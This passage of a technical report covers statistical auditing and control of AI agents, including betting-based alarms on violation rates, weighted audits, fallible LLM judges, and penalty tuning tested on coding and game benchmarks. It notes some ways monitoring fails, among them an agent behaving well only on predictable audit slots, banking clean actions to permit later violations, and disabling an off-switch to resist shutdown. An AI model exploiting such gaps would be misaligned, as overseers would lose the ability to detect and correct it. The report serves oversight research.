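$$0.03 \ln 3 + 0.97 \ln \frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.01316$$

per audited action. With $\alpha$ at 5% the threshold is 20, and $\ln 20 / 0.01316$ gives about 228 audited actions. If the auditor examines a random tenth of all actions, the agent takes about 2,280 actions before the alarm, and about 68 of them are violations.

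Allowing for overshoot, the true average is between 228 and 311 audited actions. The number varies a lot between deployments, but fewer than one in five would take more than 500.

| True rate (permitted rate 1%) | Audited actions to reach 20 | All actions, if one in ten is audited |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 210 |
| 5% | 73 | 730 |
| 3% | 228 | 2,280 |
| 2% | 765 | 7,650 |
| 1.5% | 2,737 | 27,400 |
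| 1.1% | 61,200 | 612,000 |

Near the limit, the number of audits is roughly $2\ln(1/\alpha)\, r(1-r)$ divided by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap quadruples the number of audits. Tightening the false alarm limit $\alpha$ has a much smaller effect. Lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the 228 audits to 350. An operator with 100 agents who wants at most a 5% chance of falsely flagging any of them can set the threshold at 2,000, which takes about 580 audits per agent.

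The table assumes that the auditor makes the best bet for the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. A bet tuned to 3% loses money on average if the true rate is below 1.8%, so it could miss a rate of 1.5% forever. Timans and colleagues instead compute the bet from the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the losses so far:

$$\lambda = \frac{\hat\mu - r}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - r)^2},$$

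with a floor of 0 and a cap of $1/(2r)$. This formula approximates the best bet, and for rare violations the approximation is cautious. At a true rate of 3%, it settles at 0.68 instead of 2.02, and detection takes about 340 audits.

### Confidence sequences for the violation rate

An alarm does not measure how high the rate is. To estimate it, the auditor can bet against every possible rate at the same time and keep the rates for which wealth has stayed below $1/\alpha$. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence. It excludes the true rate only if wealth from the bet against that rate reaches $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ over the whole audit.

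One version spreads the starting wealth evenly over all possible alternatives. After $n$ audited actions with $k$ violations, it keeps a rate $p$ if

$$(n+1)\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k} > \alpha .$$

With 30 violations in 1,000 audited actions, the 95% interval for the violation rate runs from 1.4% to 5.5%. An ordinary 95% interval, which assumes the sample size was fixed in advance, would be narrower, from about 2.0% to 4.3%.

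If the true rate is 3%, the lower end of this confidence sequence would typically pass 1% after about 530 audits. That is more than twice the 228 audits an auditor who correctly guessed 3% would need. This version also requires a constant rate. Timans and colleagues describe an earlier approach that bounds the average rate so far and can be used if the rate drifts.

A lack of alarms may only mean that the auditor has examined few actions, but an upper end below 1% is evidence that the agent has kept to its limit. However, Timans and colleagues note that such evidence applies to future actions only if their distribution stays the same.

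### Agents that get worse after a good start

Early good behaviour can delay the detection of later violations. Suppose an agent commits violations at a rate of 0.5% for the first 1,000 audited actions and 3% afterwards. An auditor who always bets as if the rate were 3% loses almost all their wealth in the first period. They then need about 1,350 further audits to raise an alarm, instead of the 228 they would need without that period. Timans and colleagues derive an approximate worst-case delay that grows with the time before the change.

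Their own betting rule avoids the losses by betting nothing while the observed rate is below the limit. But the rule uses the average over the whole history, which reacts slowly. In this example, the auditor would start betting again only after about 250 audits at the higher rate. Computing the bet from a window of recent results shortens this wait. The guarantee still holds because the window affects only the size of the bet. If the auditor also deleted old losses from the wealth, that would amount to adding new money, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

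Timans and colleagues tested the betting monitor on an image classifier that had to recognise unfamiliar pictures, whose share rose in stages. The permitted error rate and the false alarm limit were both 10%, and the monitor received one labelled image per step. Its average delay in raising an alarm was 563 steps without a window and 349 with a window of 50. A simpler monitor, which raised an alarm when the average error in the window exceeded 10%, took 77 steps. However, its false alarm rate was above 10% for 71% of the classifier's possible decision thresholds, while the betting monitor raised no false alarms at any of them.

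The betting monitor's delay fell to 176 steps with ten labels per step, though this meant five times as many labels. The average delay was 239 days on satellite images in which land use changed over the years, with one label per simulated day and a one-year window. These tests monitored many decision thresholds in parallel. The guarantee covers each threshold separately, so it does not apply to an operator who keeps switching to whichever one looks best.

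Another remedy, used by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, is to divide the starting wealth among bets that begin at different times. Suppose the auditor starts a new bet every 100 audits and gives the $k$-th bet a share of $1/(k(k+1))$. The eleventh bet starts after the 1,000 good actions above, so it still has its full share, 1/132 of the starting wealth. It has to grow 2,640-fold to reach 20, which takes about 600 audits at a 3% violation rate, less than half the 1,350 a single bet needs.

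### Which actions to audit

An action's outcome must not affect its chance of being audited. Suppose the auditor examines only actions that users complained about, and a fifth of these are violations. Wealth then reaches 20 after about 15 audits, even if the agent keeps to the operator's 1% limit across all its actions.

A schedule fixed in advance, such as every tenth action, prevents this kind of false alarm. But an agent that could predict the schedule might behave well only on those actions, and the audit would then raise no alarm. It is safer to draw the sample at random from the log after the agent has acted, without looking at the outcomes.

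The chance of an audit may depend on what the auditor knew before the outcome. For example, an auditor may want to examine half of all actions that touch a production database and only a few of the routine ones. To correct for the difference, the auditor divides each observed loss by the action's chance $q$ of an audit:

$$Z = \begin{cases} L/q & \text{if the auditor examines the action,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

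On average over the random draw, $Z$ equals $q \times L/q = L$, the loss the auditor would have recorded by examining every action.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 risky actions and 9,000 routine ones, and the auditor examines half of the risky actions and 5% of the routine ones. The auditor finds ten violations among the risky actions and two among the routine ones. The raw rate is 12 out of 950, or 1.3%, which appears to exceed the 1% limit. Weighting each violation by the inverse of its audit rate gives an estimate of $10/0.5 + 2/0.05 = 60$ violations in 10,000 actions, or 0.6%.

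The auditor can put $Z$ in place of $L$ in the wealth formula, with one factor for every action whether examined or not. Giving some actions a higher chance of being audited than others can speed up detection. Suppose the overall violation rate is 3%, but a tenth of actions are recognisably risky, and 21% of these are violations compared with 1% of the rest. Detecting the breach takes about 2,310 actions if the auditor examines a random tenth of everything, but about 850 if half of the same budget goes to the risky tenth. The chances must not be too small, because a violation found at a chance of 0.1% counts as a thousand violations, and a violation in a category that nobody audits never counts.

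*CELEUS* (2026) applies this weighting to a fixed pool of cases, such as a benchmark or the finished log of a month's work. It chooses cases one at a time, favouring those whose results are hardest to predict, and produces a confidence sequence for the pool's average. In tests on language models, it reached the desired precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated cases than other methods. To extend the interval to future cases, *CELEUS* assumes that they come from the same distribution as the pool and adds a margin that depends on the pool's size. For 10,000 actions, with half of a 5% error allowance reserved for this step, the margin is 1.5 percentage points on each side. Because this margin is larger than 1%, an auditor checking a 1% limit could use the method to judge last month's actions but would learn little about next month's.

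### Searching for weak spots and changes

A low average violation rate can hide a serious weakness. If database migrations make up 5% of an agent's tasks, and it commits violations on 15% of them and on 0.26% of its other tasks, its overall rate is 1%. A random audit would take a long time to find this weakness, and an experienced reviewer would rather check the tasks they suspect are risky.

Zhou and colleagues' method lets the auditor search for weak groups of cases without giving up the false alarm guarantee. At each step, the auditor picks a group based on earlier results, draws a random case from it and bets that the system does worse than a required standard. The hypothesis being tested is that the system meets the standard on every group above a minimum size, which was 5% of all cases in the experiments. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor can't gain an advantage by choosing groups,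 because there is no weak group to find. The method assumes that results are independent given the cases, which excludes an agent that changes its behaviour during the audit. It also does not estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for failures.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions with at least 85% accuracy in biology and physics but did worse in chemistry. They repeated each audit 100 times, with a maximum of 250 questions per audit. An auditor who knew about the weakness could detect it in 15–25 questions. Auditors who had to find it themselves detected it most often when they both estimated the failure rate as they went and divided their wealth among several starting times.

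The second experiment audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement was below the required 83% in 11 of 28 categories and as low as 58% in one. The auditor received only numerical representations of the text, yet it learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Some audits in the study reached a conclusion after only 20 observations because the failure rates were far from the limit. By the calculation used for the table above, detecting a 40% failure rate when the limit is 15% takes about 16 observations.

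The method can also end an audit in the system's favour. After a set number of attempts, 40 in the main experiments, the auditor starts a second bet that the search is not finding a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reach this verdict any earlier. A pass shows only that this search did not find a weak group. In the simulations, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had one. A pass shows that no weak group exists only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any existing weak group, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

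*WATCH* (2025) tests whether the data have changed. It builds on conformal test martingales, which rank each new score among earlier ones and bet on the result. Suppose a bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 if the score is in the top half and by 0.5 if it is in the bottom half. If nothing has changed, a new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the bet is fair. If an update pushes 80% of an agent's scores into the top half, wealth reaches 20 after about 16 observations. *WATCH* weights the data to adapt to mild changes in the inputs, such as a different mix of familiar tasks. It aims to raise an alarm only if the inputs become unlike anything seen before or the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and to identify which happened.

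On real datasets, *WATCH* detected harmful changes faster than monitors that track the error rate directly. But a change in the data does not necessarily mean that an agent has exceeded its permitted violation rate. A monitor that looks for changes can also miss an agent that has committed violations on a constant 3% of its actions since the first day, so an operator with a 1% limit also needs to test the rate.

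### Late, missing and wrong labels

These calculations assume that the auditor learns the correct label soon after the action, but a vulnerability in a software patch may go unnoticed for months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the auditor examines 100 of them, 228 audits take a little over two days. If each label takes 90 days, the alarm comes after about 92 days. By then, an agent with a 3% violation rate will have committed almost 2,800 violations, compared with 68 if labels were immediate.

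Late labels can cause false alarms when violations are labeled sooner than clean actions, though lateness alone does not. For example, a complaint may reveal a violation within days, while an action counts as clean only after 90 days without a complaint. An auditor who enters labels as they arrive will at first see only violations. The auditor can avoid this by waiting until 90 days after each action to settle the bet on it. The guarantee then applies to violations discovered within 90 days.

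Signals that need no labels can fill part of the gap. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of such signals detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but missed every change that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. No method that uses only the inputs could have detected those changes. The equivalent for a coding agent would be starting to write less secure code while receiving the same requests as before.

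Some audited cases never get a label, because the log is incomplete or the reviewer can't decide. If 1,000 audits find eight violations and leave 30 cases undecided, the rate in the sample is between 0.8% and 3.8%. Counting undecided cases as clean preserves the limit on false alarms, since it can only lower the losses. It also makes detection harder, especially if violations are more difficult to judge than acceptable actions. An auditor who wants to show that the agent is within its limit has to count undecided cases as violations.

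Many operators would use a language model as a judge to label the actions. The guarantee then applies to the rate of violations the judge reports, which can differ from the true rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable actions. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate of 2.4%, and the auditor will eventually raise an alarm. If the judge instead never flags an acceptable action but misses 70% of violations, a true rate of 3% will look like 0.9%, and the same audit would probably raise no alarm. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) warn that labels from language models can produce substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals even when the labels are fairly accurate.

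A random sample of human checks can correct the bias. *CELEUS* does this by using a model's predictions for cases nobody has evaluated and adjusting them by the errors found in the cases that have been. For a stream of actions, the corrected loss is

$$Z = J + \frac{A}{q}(L - J),$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict, $L$ is the human's, $q$ is the chance of a human check, and $A$ is 1 if a human checks the action and 0 otherwise. The average of $Z$ over the random checks is $L$, however bad the judge is. But with $q$ at 10%, a false accusation that a human corrects counts as −9, so the auditor has to keep the bets small enough that wealth cannot become negative.

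Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 actions, or 2%. Humans check a random 1,000 and find that the judge wrongly flagged 12 and missed five. The corrected rate is $2\% - 1.2\% + 0.5\% = 1.3\%$. The human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate, because the judge made 17 errors in a sample with about 13 violations. With this correction, a judge reduces the number of human checks needed only if it errs less often than the agent commits violations, which is difficult when violations are rare. *CELEUS* used models with 7–8 billion parameters to predict the results of larger ones, which reduced the number of evaluations needed by 10–23%.

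Cho and colleagues consider decisions whose correctness nobody observes. For example, a coding agent may change a website to increase engagement, and experiments with users provide only noisy evidence of whether it succeeded. Their method summarises the evidence against each decision as an e-value $e_i$, a non-negative number with an expected value of at most 1 if the decision was correct. In the simplest version, each decision adds $2 - e_i$ to an estimate of how many were correct, or nothing if $e_i$ is above 2. A correct decision adds at least 1 on average and a wrong one at least 0, so on average the estimate is at least the true number of correct decisions. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, three with an e-value of 5, four with 1 and three with 0.6. The estimate is $0 + 4 + 4.2 = 8.2$. The estimate is an upper bound only on average over deployments, so in any one deployment the agent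 may have made more correct decisions than estimated.

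## Adjusting an agent's caution from observed violations

An overseer can use each labelled violation to adjust how cautiously an agent acts, whereas an audit can only show that the agent commits too many violations. The simplest way is to set the agent's caution with a single number, $\lambda$, which rises after each violation and falls a little after each clean action. (In earlier sections, $\lambda$ was the size of a bet.) This gives a long-run average guarantee for any sequence of tasks, including tasks that the agent's own actions have changed.

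### From prediction intervals to decisions

The method grew out of forecasting. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) wanted intervals that contain the true outcome a chosen share of the time, say 90%, even if the data change. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. It did well on the daily volatility of all 12 stocks they tested, while intervals with a fixed nominal level failed badly for some, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The proved bound is much weaker than these results. With their step size, the average miss rate after $T$ days is guaranteed to be within $181/T$ of the target, which is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 days but 36 points after 500.

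*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the same correction directly to decisions. The researchers simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recordings of real pedestrians. One planner used adaptive conformal inference to draw a region around each pedestrian's predicted path. After a wrong prediction, the regions expanded and often left the robot nowhere to go, even if the mispredicted pedestrian was far away. The researchers' own planner adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, and the robot reached its goal about 29% sooner.

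The update rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(L_t - \alpha),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size. (Lekeufack and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that a lower $\lambda$ means more caution.) With a 5% target, a violation raises $\lambda$ by $0.95\eta$ and a clean action lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so it takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation.

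### Why the average stays near the target

The rule works only if enough caution prevents violations. Lekeufack and colleagues consider a family of decision rules, one for each value of $\lambda$. The family is *eventually safe* if, for some level $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and some number of steps $K$, keeping $\lambda$ at or above $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ for $K$ steps in a row guarantees that the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target, whatever the environment does. $K$ can be larger than 1 because even a very cautious robot may need several steps to turn away from a person.

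To derive the bound, add up the updates over the first $T$ steps:

$$\lambda_{T+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (L_t - \alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

This is plain algebra, with no assumption about the data. The average loss can exceed the target only to the extent that $\lambda$ has risen. In the simplest case, $K = 1$ and there are no violations at all at or above $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. Then $\lambda$ can rise only from a value below $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, and by at most $\eta$ in one step, so it never exceeds $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta$ (provided it doesn't start above that). Therefore

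$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

For larger $K$, the 1 in the numerator becomes $K$.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, the safe level is 1, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the target is 5%. The bound is then 5% plus $11/T$, which gives 16% after 100 actions, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.11% after 10,000. The agent can commit eleven violations in a row at the start. Each one raises $\lambda$ by 0.095, so $\lambda$ is 0.95 after ten violations, still below the safe level, and 1.045 after the eleventh. The agent then has to take ten clean actions before $\lambda$ drops below 1. From there, the worst possible agent commits one violation in every 20 actions, which brings its total to 15 after 100 actions, one fewer than the bound allows. Overman and Bayati prove that no analysis of this update rule can improve the correction term by more than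 a constant factor.

The agent can also build up an allowance for later violations. If it commits no violations for 1,000 actions, $\lambda$ falls from 0 to −5, and the agent can then commit 64 in a row before $\lambda$ reaches the safe level. The overseer can prevent this by never letting $\lambda$ fall below 0. This floor can only make the agent more cautious, so the bound still holds, and it now covers any $T$ consecutive actions instead of only the first $T$. In the example, the agent can then commit at most eleven violations in a row.

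### What the step size can hide

A larger step size shrinks the correction term. With $\eta = 100$ and a floor at 0, the term is only $1.01/T$. But a single violation then raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 95, and $\lambda$ stays above the safe level for 19 actions before returning to 0. The agent alternates between maximum caution and none. Its average violation rate is on target, but its caution depends only on how many actions ago the last violation occurred, not on how risky the current action looks.

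A forecaster can meet an average guarantee without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a forecaster that achieves 90% coverage by giving the widest possible interval for the first 90% of the time and the narrowest for the rest. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) explains that a correct long-run average does not rule out useless prediction sets. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) notes that the chance of an error at a given moment can be far from the target even if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

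In such stable conditions, the overseer can adjust the threshold in smaller and smaller steps. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that for prediction sets, a suitable schedule of shrinking steps keeps the average guarantee and lets the threshold settle at the right value. But if the agent may change next week, small steps make the overseer slow to respond. Gibbs and Candès recommend larger steps when the data shift more, though these make the threshold less stable.

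### Penalising changes relative to doing nothing

To use the update rule on an agent, an overseer needs a family of decision rules that becomes harmless as $\lambda$ rises. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) provides most of what is needed. Its method, Attainable Utility Preservation, was designed for agents that learn from rewards, in case the designers have specified the wrong reward. The method is based on the idea that serious mistakes tend to interfere with many goals at once. For example, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make any of that machine's products. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of other goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

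The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most future reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty, scaled by how much it could achieve on the auxiliary goals by doing nothing.

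The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent could otherwise resist correction without being penalized. If the developers were about to shut the agent down, disabling the off-switch would improve its prospects on almost every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. The comparison with doing nothing restarts at each step because a comparison with never having acted could encourage the agent to undo its own work. Under that comparison, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would be penalized for as long as the vase stayed intact, so it could collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

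Looking only one step ahead can make the penalty far too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, and each later step counts for 99.6% of the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249 if the agent can still disable its off switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is 1 instead of 250. Turner and colleagues correct this by using a model of the environment to compare acting now with doing nothing, when the agent does nothing for several more steps in both cases.

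In five small grid worlds, the version with this correction completed its tasks without side effects and did not resist shutdown. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of them, for example by pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. But the designers had to choose $\lambda$. In these tests, the agent never finished its task if $\lambda$ was above 1, and side effects returned if $\lambda$ was too small. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, relate the remaining problems of such penalties to basic design choices like this one.

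### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, sets $\lambda$ with the update rule of Conformal Decision Theory. It replaces the future rewards $Q_i$, which nobody can compute for a coding agent, with any scores that overseers can give.

At each step, the agent proposes a list of candidate actions and rates each one with a utility $U(a)$. The list always includes a *baseline action* $a_0$, a safe default such as deferring or doing nothing. Each overseer $i$ gives every candidate a score $q_i(a)$. The penalty for a candidate is the total difference between its scores and those of the baseline:

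$$\Delta(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\,\big|.$$

The system then carries out the candidate with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda\,\Delta(a)$, choosing the baseline if there is a tie. Once the loss is known, it updates $\lambda$.

For example, suppose three overseers score the following candidates between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Utility | Overseers' scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
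| Rewrite the module | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Change one function | 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Baseline: defer | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is 0, the system rewrites the module. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.43, it changes one function instead, because the rewrite's penalty outweighs its gain in utility. When $\lambda$ is 2 or more, it always defers. The overseers don't have to agree with each other or know the best action.

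Because the penalty uses absolute values, an action that all three overseers score 0.2 above the baseline gets a penalty of 0.6, the same as one they all score 0.2 below it. Turner and colleagues had a reason to penalise gains, because greater ability to pursue other goals could mean resistance to shutdown. A higher score from a code reviewer doesn't suggest that risk, so the method can discourage a patch because the reviewers like it better than the baseline. A floor of 0 on $\lambda$ is also useful under this rule in particular, since a negative value would turn the penalty into a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline.

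Overman and Bayati's theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, a baseline that never causes a violation, and a penalty above zero for every other candidate. In each situation, the system chooses the baseline once $\lambda$ reaches the largest value of $\frac{U(a)-U(a_0)}{\Delta(a)}$ among the other candidates. The largest such value over all situations, or 0 if none is positive, is a safe level, which they call $\bar\lambda$. Their theorem is the bound derived above, with $\bar\lambda$ in place of $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$.

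More accurate overseers lower the safe level of $\lambda$. Suppose no candidate's utility exceeds the baseline's by more than 1, and every harmful candidate has a penalty of at least 0.5. A $\lambda$ of 2 is then enough to prevent violations. If scoring errors add up to at most 0.2 across the overseers, they can change a penalty by up to 0.4, because the baseline's scores may be wrong too. The smallest penalty for a harmful action could then be 0.1, which raises the safe level to 10. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0, the correction term after 1,000 actions rises from 2.1 to 10.1 percentage points.

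However, the theorem does not require the overseers to be accurate. Even if their scores were random, the average would still converge to the target or below, as long as the penalties never came too close to zero. The agent would fall back on the baseline more often. A violation rate near the target is therefore evidence that the controller works. To find out whether the overseers help, an operator has to look at how much useful work the agent still does.

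### Noisy and delayed labels

The controller needs to know the loss of each action. Suppose it sees $L_t$ plus an error that averages zero, given everything that came before. Let $\sigma$ measure the size of the error (for errors within a fixed range, half the width of that range is enough). For any $T$ chosen in advance, Overman and Bayati prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_1)/\eta+1}{T} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{T}}.$$

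With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the last term is 12.2 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.2 after 10,000.

This version also covers random audits. If an auditor examines a tenth of all actions, the controller can count each violation found as a loss of 10. But the errors then span a range of 10, so $\sigma$ is 5, and the last term takes a million actions to fall to 1.2 points.

Systematic errors by the judge do not average out. If the judge misses 70% of violations at random, a reported rate of 5% can mean a true rate of 16.7%. False alarms can make the agent too cautious to act. If the judge wrongly flags 6% of baseline actions and the target is 5%, $\lambda$ keeps rising on average even when the agent only defers.

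For labels that arrive up to $D$ steps late, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_1)/\eta+D+1}{T}.$$

In the earlier example with a safe level of 1, a delay of 50 actions raises the bound after 10,000 actions from 5.11% to 5.61%. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a delay of 90 days means $D = 90{,}000$. The correction term is still 25 percentage points after a year and takes about 25 years to fall to one point. The agent can also do a lot of damage in the 90 days before the first label changes its behaviour.

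### Results on separate coding tasks

Overman and Bayati's main experiment used 300 SWE-bench Lite problems and ten reviewers per patch. The baseline was the patch the agent wrote with its smallest step allowance, and each patch's utility was proportional to the step allowance used to write it. The step size was 0.3, with a floor at 0. The last column of the table below, calculated for this report as a comparison, gives the expected share of problems solved if the overseer ignored the reviews and picked at random between the baseline and the most thorough patch, in proportions that lead to the same violation rate.

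| Rule | Misaligned patches released | Problems solved | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 15% target | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

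The violation rates followed the targets closely. At the 5% target, the agent solved 43 problems, compared with 36 for the baseline alone. Random choice would have solved about 41, so the reviews account for only about two of the seven extra problems. The method did better than random choice at every target, but only by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, a small gain for ten reviews per patch. A problem counts as solved if its patch passes the tests, even if the patch is misaligned.

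The theorem's guarantee was much weaker than the experimental result. The largest possible difference in utility was 11/12. If the reviewers gave whole-number scores out of ten, the smallest penalty above zero was 0.1, so the safe level could be as high as 9.2. With a starting level of 0, the bound for a 5% target after 300 problems is then 15.5%, three times the observed rate.

The target can be met with fewer overseers. In a repetition with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers, the rate of misaligned patches under a 5% target was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. A lower target can make the system defer more often. In an earlier version of the experiment, with simpler tasks for the overseers, the system deferred on 66.5% of problems with a 5% target and 21.1% with a 20% target.

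### When conditions change

Overman and Bayati compared their method with an adaptive majority vote. Each of the ten reviewers accepts or rejects a patch depending on whether its score passes a threshold, and the system releases the highest-utility patch that the majority accepts. After every problem, the system refits the threshold to all past data so that the overall violation rate would have matched the target. The two methods did about equally well while the share of thorough patches with a misaligned instruction stayed constant. To test them under a shift, Overman and Bayati set this share at 20% for the first 100 problems, 80% for the next 100 and 20% for the last 100.

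| Target | Method | First 100 | Middle 100 | Last 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Calibrated Collective Oversight | 6.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 5% | Adaptive majority vote | 8.8% | 18.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | Calibrated Collective Oversight | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| 10% | Adaptive majority vote | 12.5% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| 15% | Calibrated Collective Oversight | 14.4% | 15.1% | 14.4% |
| 15% | Adaptive majority vote | 14.9% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

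The vote reacted slowly because its threshold depended on the whole history, so the slow reaction is little evidence against voting as a way to combine reviews. An overseer could use the same update rule to raise the vote's threshold after each violation and lower it after each clean patch. A high enough threshold would reject everything except the baseline, so the family would be eventually safe and Conformal Decision Theory would give it the same kind of guarantee.

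A fixed $\lambda$ has a similar weakness. Overman and Bayati simulated an agent that had to reach a goal without harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. They compared a fixed penalty with an adjusted one at almost equal violation rates, 22.5% and 22.9%. The agent with the adjusted penalty earned a reward of 70 instead of 62 because it took more risks in winter and fewer in summer. Its violation rate also varied much less between simulations.

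### Results over a sequence of choices

The coding problems were separate tasks, so a bad patch on one had no effect on the next. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games, is closer to an agent's working conditions because each choice changes the story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five overseers built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option on matters such as honesty and fairness. The results below are from *Hero of Kendrickstone*, with 100 steps and ten random seeds.

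| Rule | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Overman and Bayati attribute the excess at the 5% target to the games being short, which gives the correction term only 100 steps to shrink. At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations with no visible loss of reward. In the second game, *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, but the reward fell from 435 to 332.

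The loss in these games was the number of ethical violations in the chosen action minus the number in the least bad option. This difference can exceed 1, which the theorem does not allow. The proof still works for losses of up to $m$ if $m$ replaces the 1 in the correction term, but the bound then applies to the average number of avoidable violations per step. With 13 categories of violation and 100 steps, the larger correction term could raise the bound by as much as 12 percentage points.

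### Testing the three conditions

The design of both experiments guaranteed that the baseline counted as harmless. The experimenters never gave the agent the misaligned instruction when it wrote the baseline patch, and accidental flaws did not count. The medium patch was equally safe, so always releasing it would also have given a violation rate of zero, and would probably have solved more than 12.0% of the problems. In the games, the baseline was defined as the option with the fewest violations, so its loss was zero even if every option was bad.

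Outside such tests, doing nothing can cause harm. In the robot simulation of Lekeufack and colleagues, pedestrians sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped because it saw no safe path. An agent can also make its own baseline unsafe. If it schedules a job on Monday that will delete the backups on Friday, deferring on Friday lets the deletion happen. The guarantee in Conformal Decision Theory allows a baseline that sometimes causes violations, but only if the average violation rate over $K$ steps stays within the target. If the target is 5% and the baseline causes violations 7% of the time, $\lambda$ rises without limit and the violation rate stays at 7%.

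Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the baseline, and violation rates ranged from 9.8% to 11.1% against a 10% target. Two of the four select the patch with the best review scores by some measure. That patch may be the misaligned one, in which case the theorem does not apply, so robustness to the choice of baseline is only an experimental finding.

The controller also has to observe violations. In the coding test, the experimenters had recorded which patches carried the instruction, so after every problem the controller received a label for whether the released patch was misaligned. In the games, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that was playing, labelled the violations. Both arrangements differ from a deployment in which a flaw may come to light months later or never. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true labels are often sparse or come from a fallible judge.

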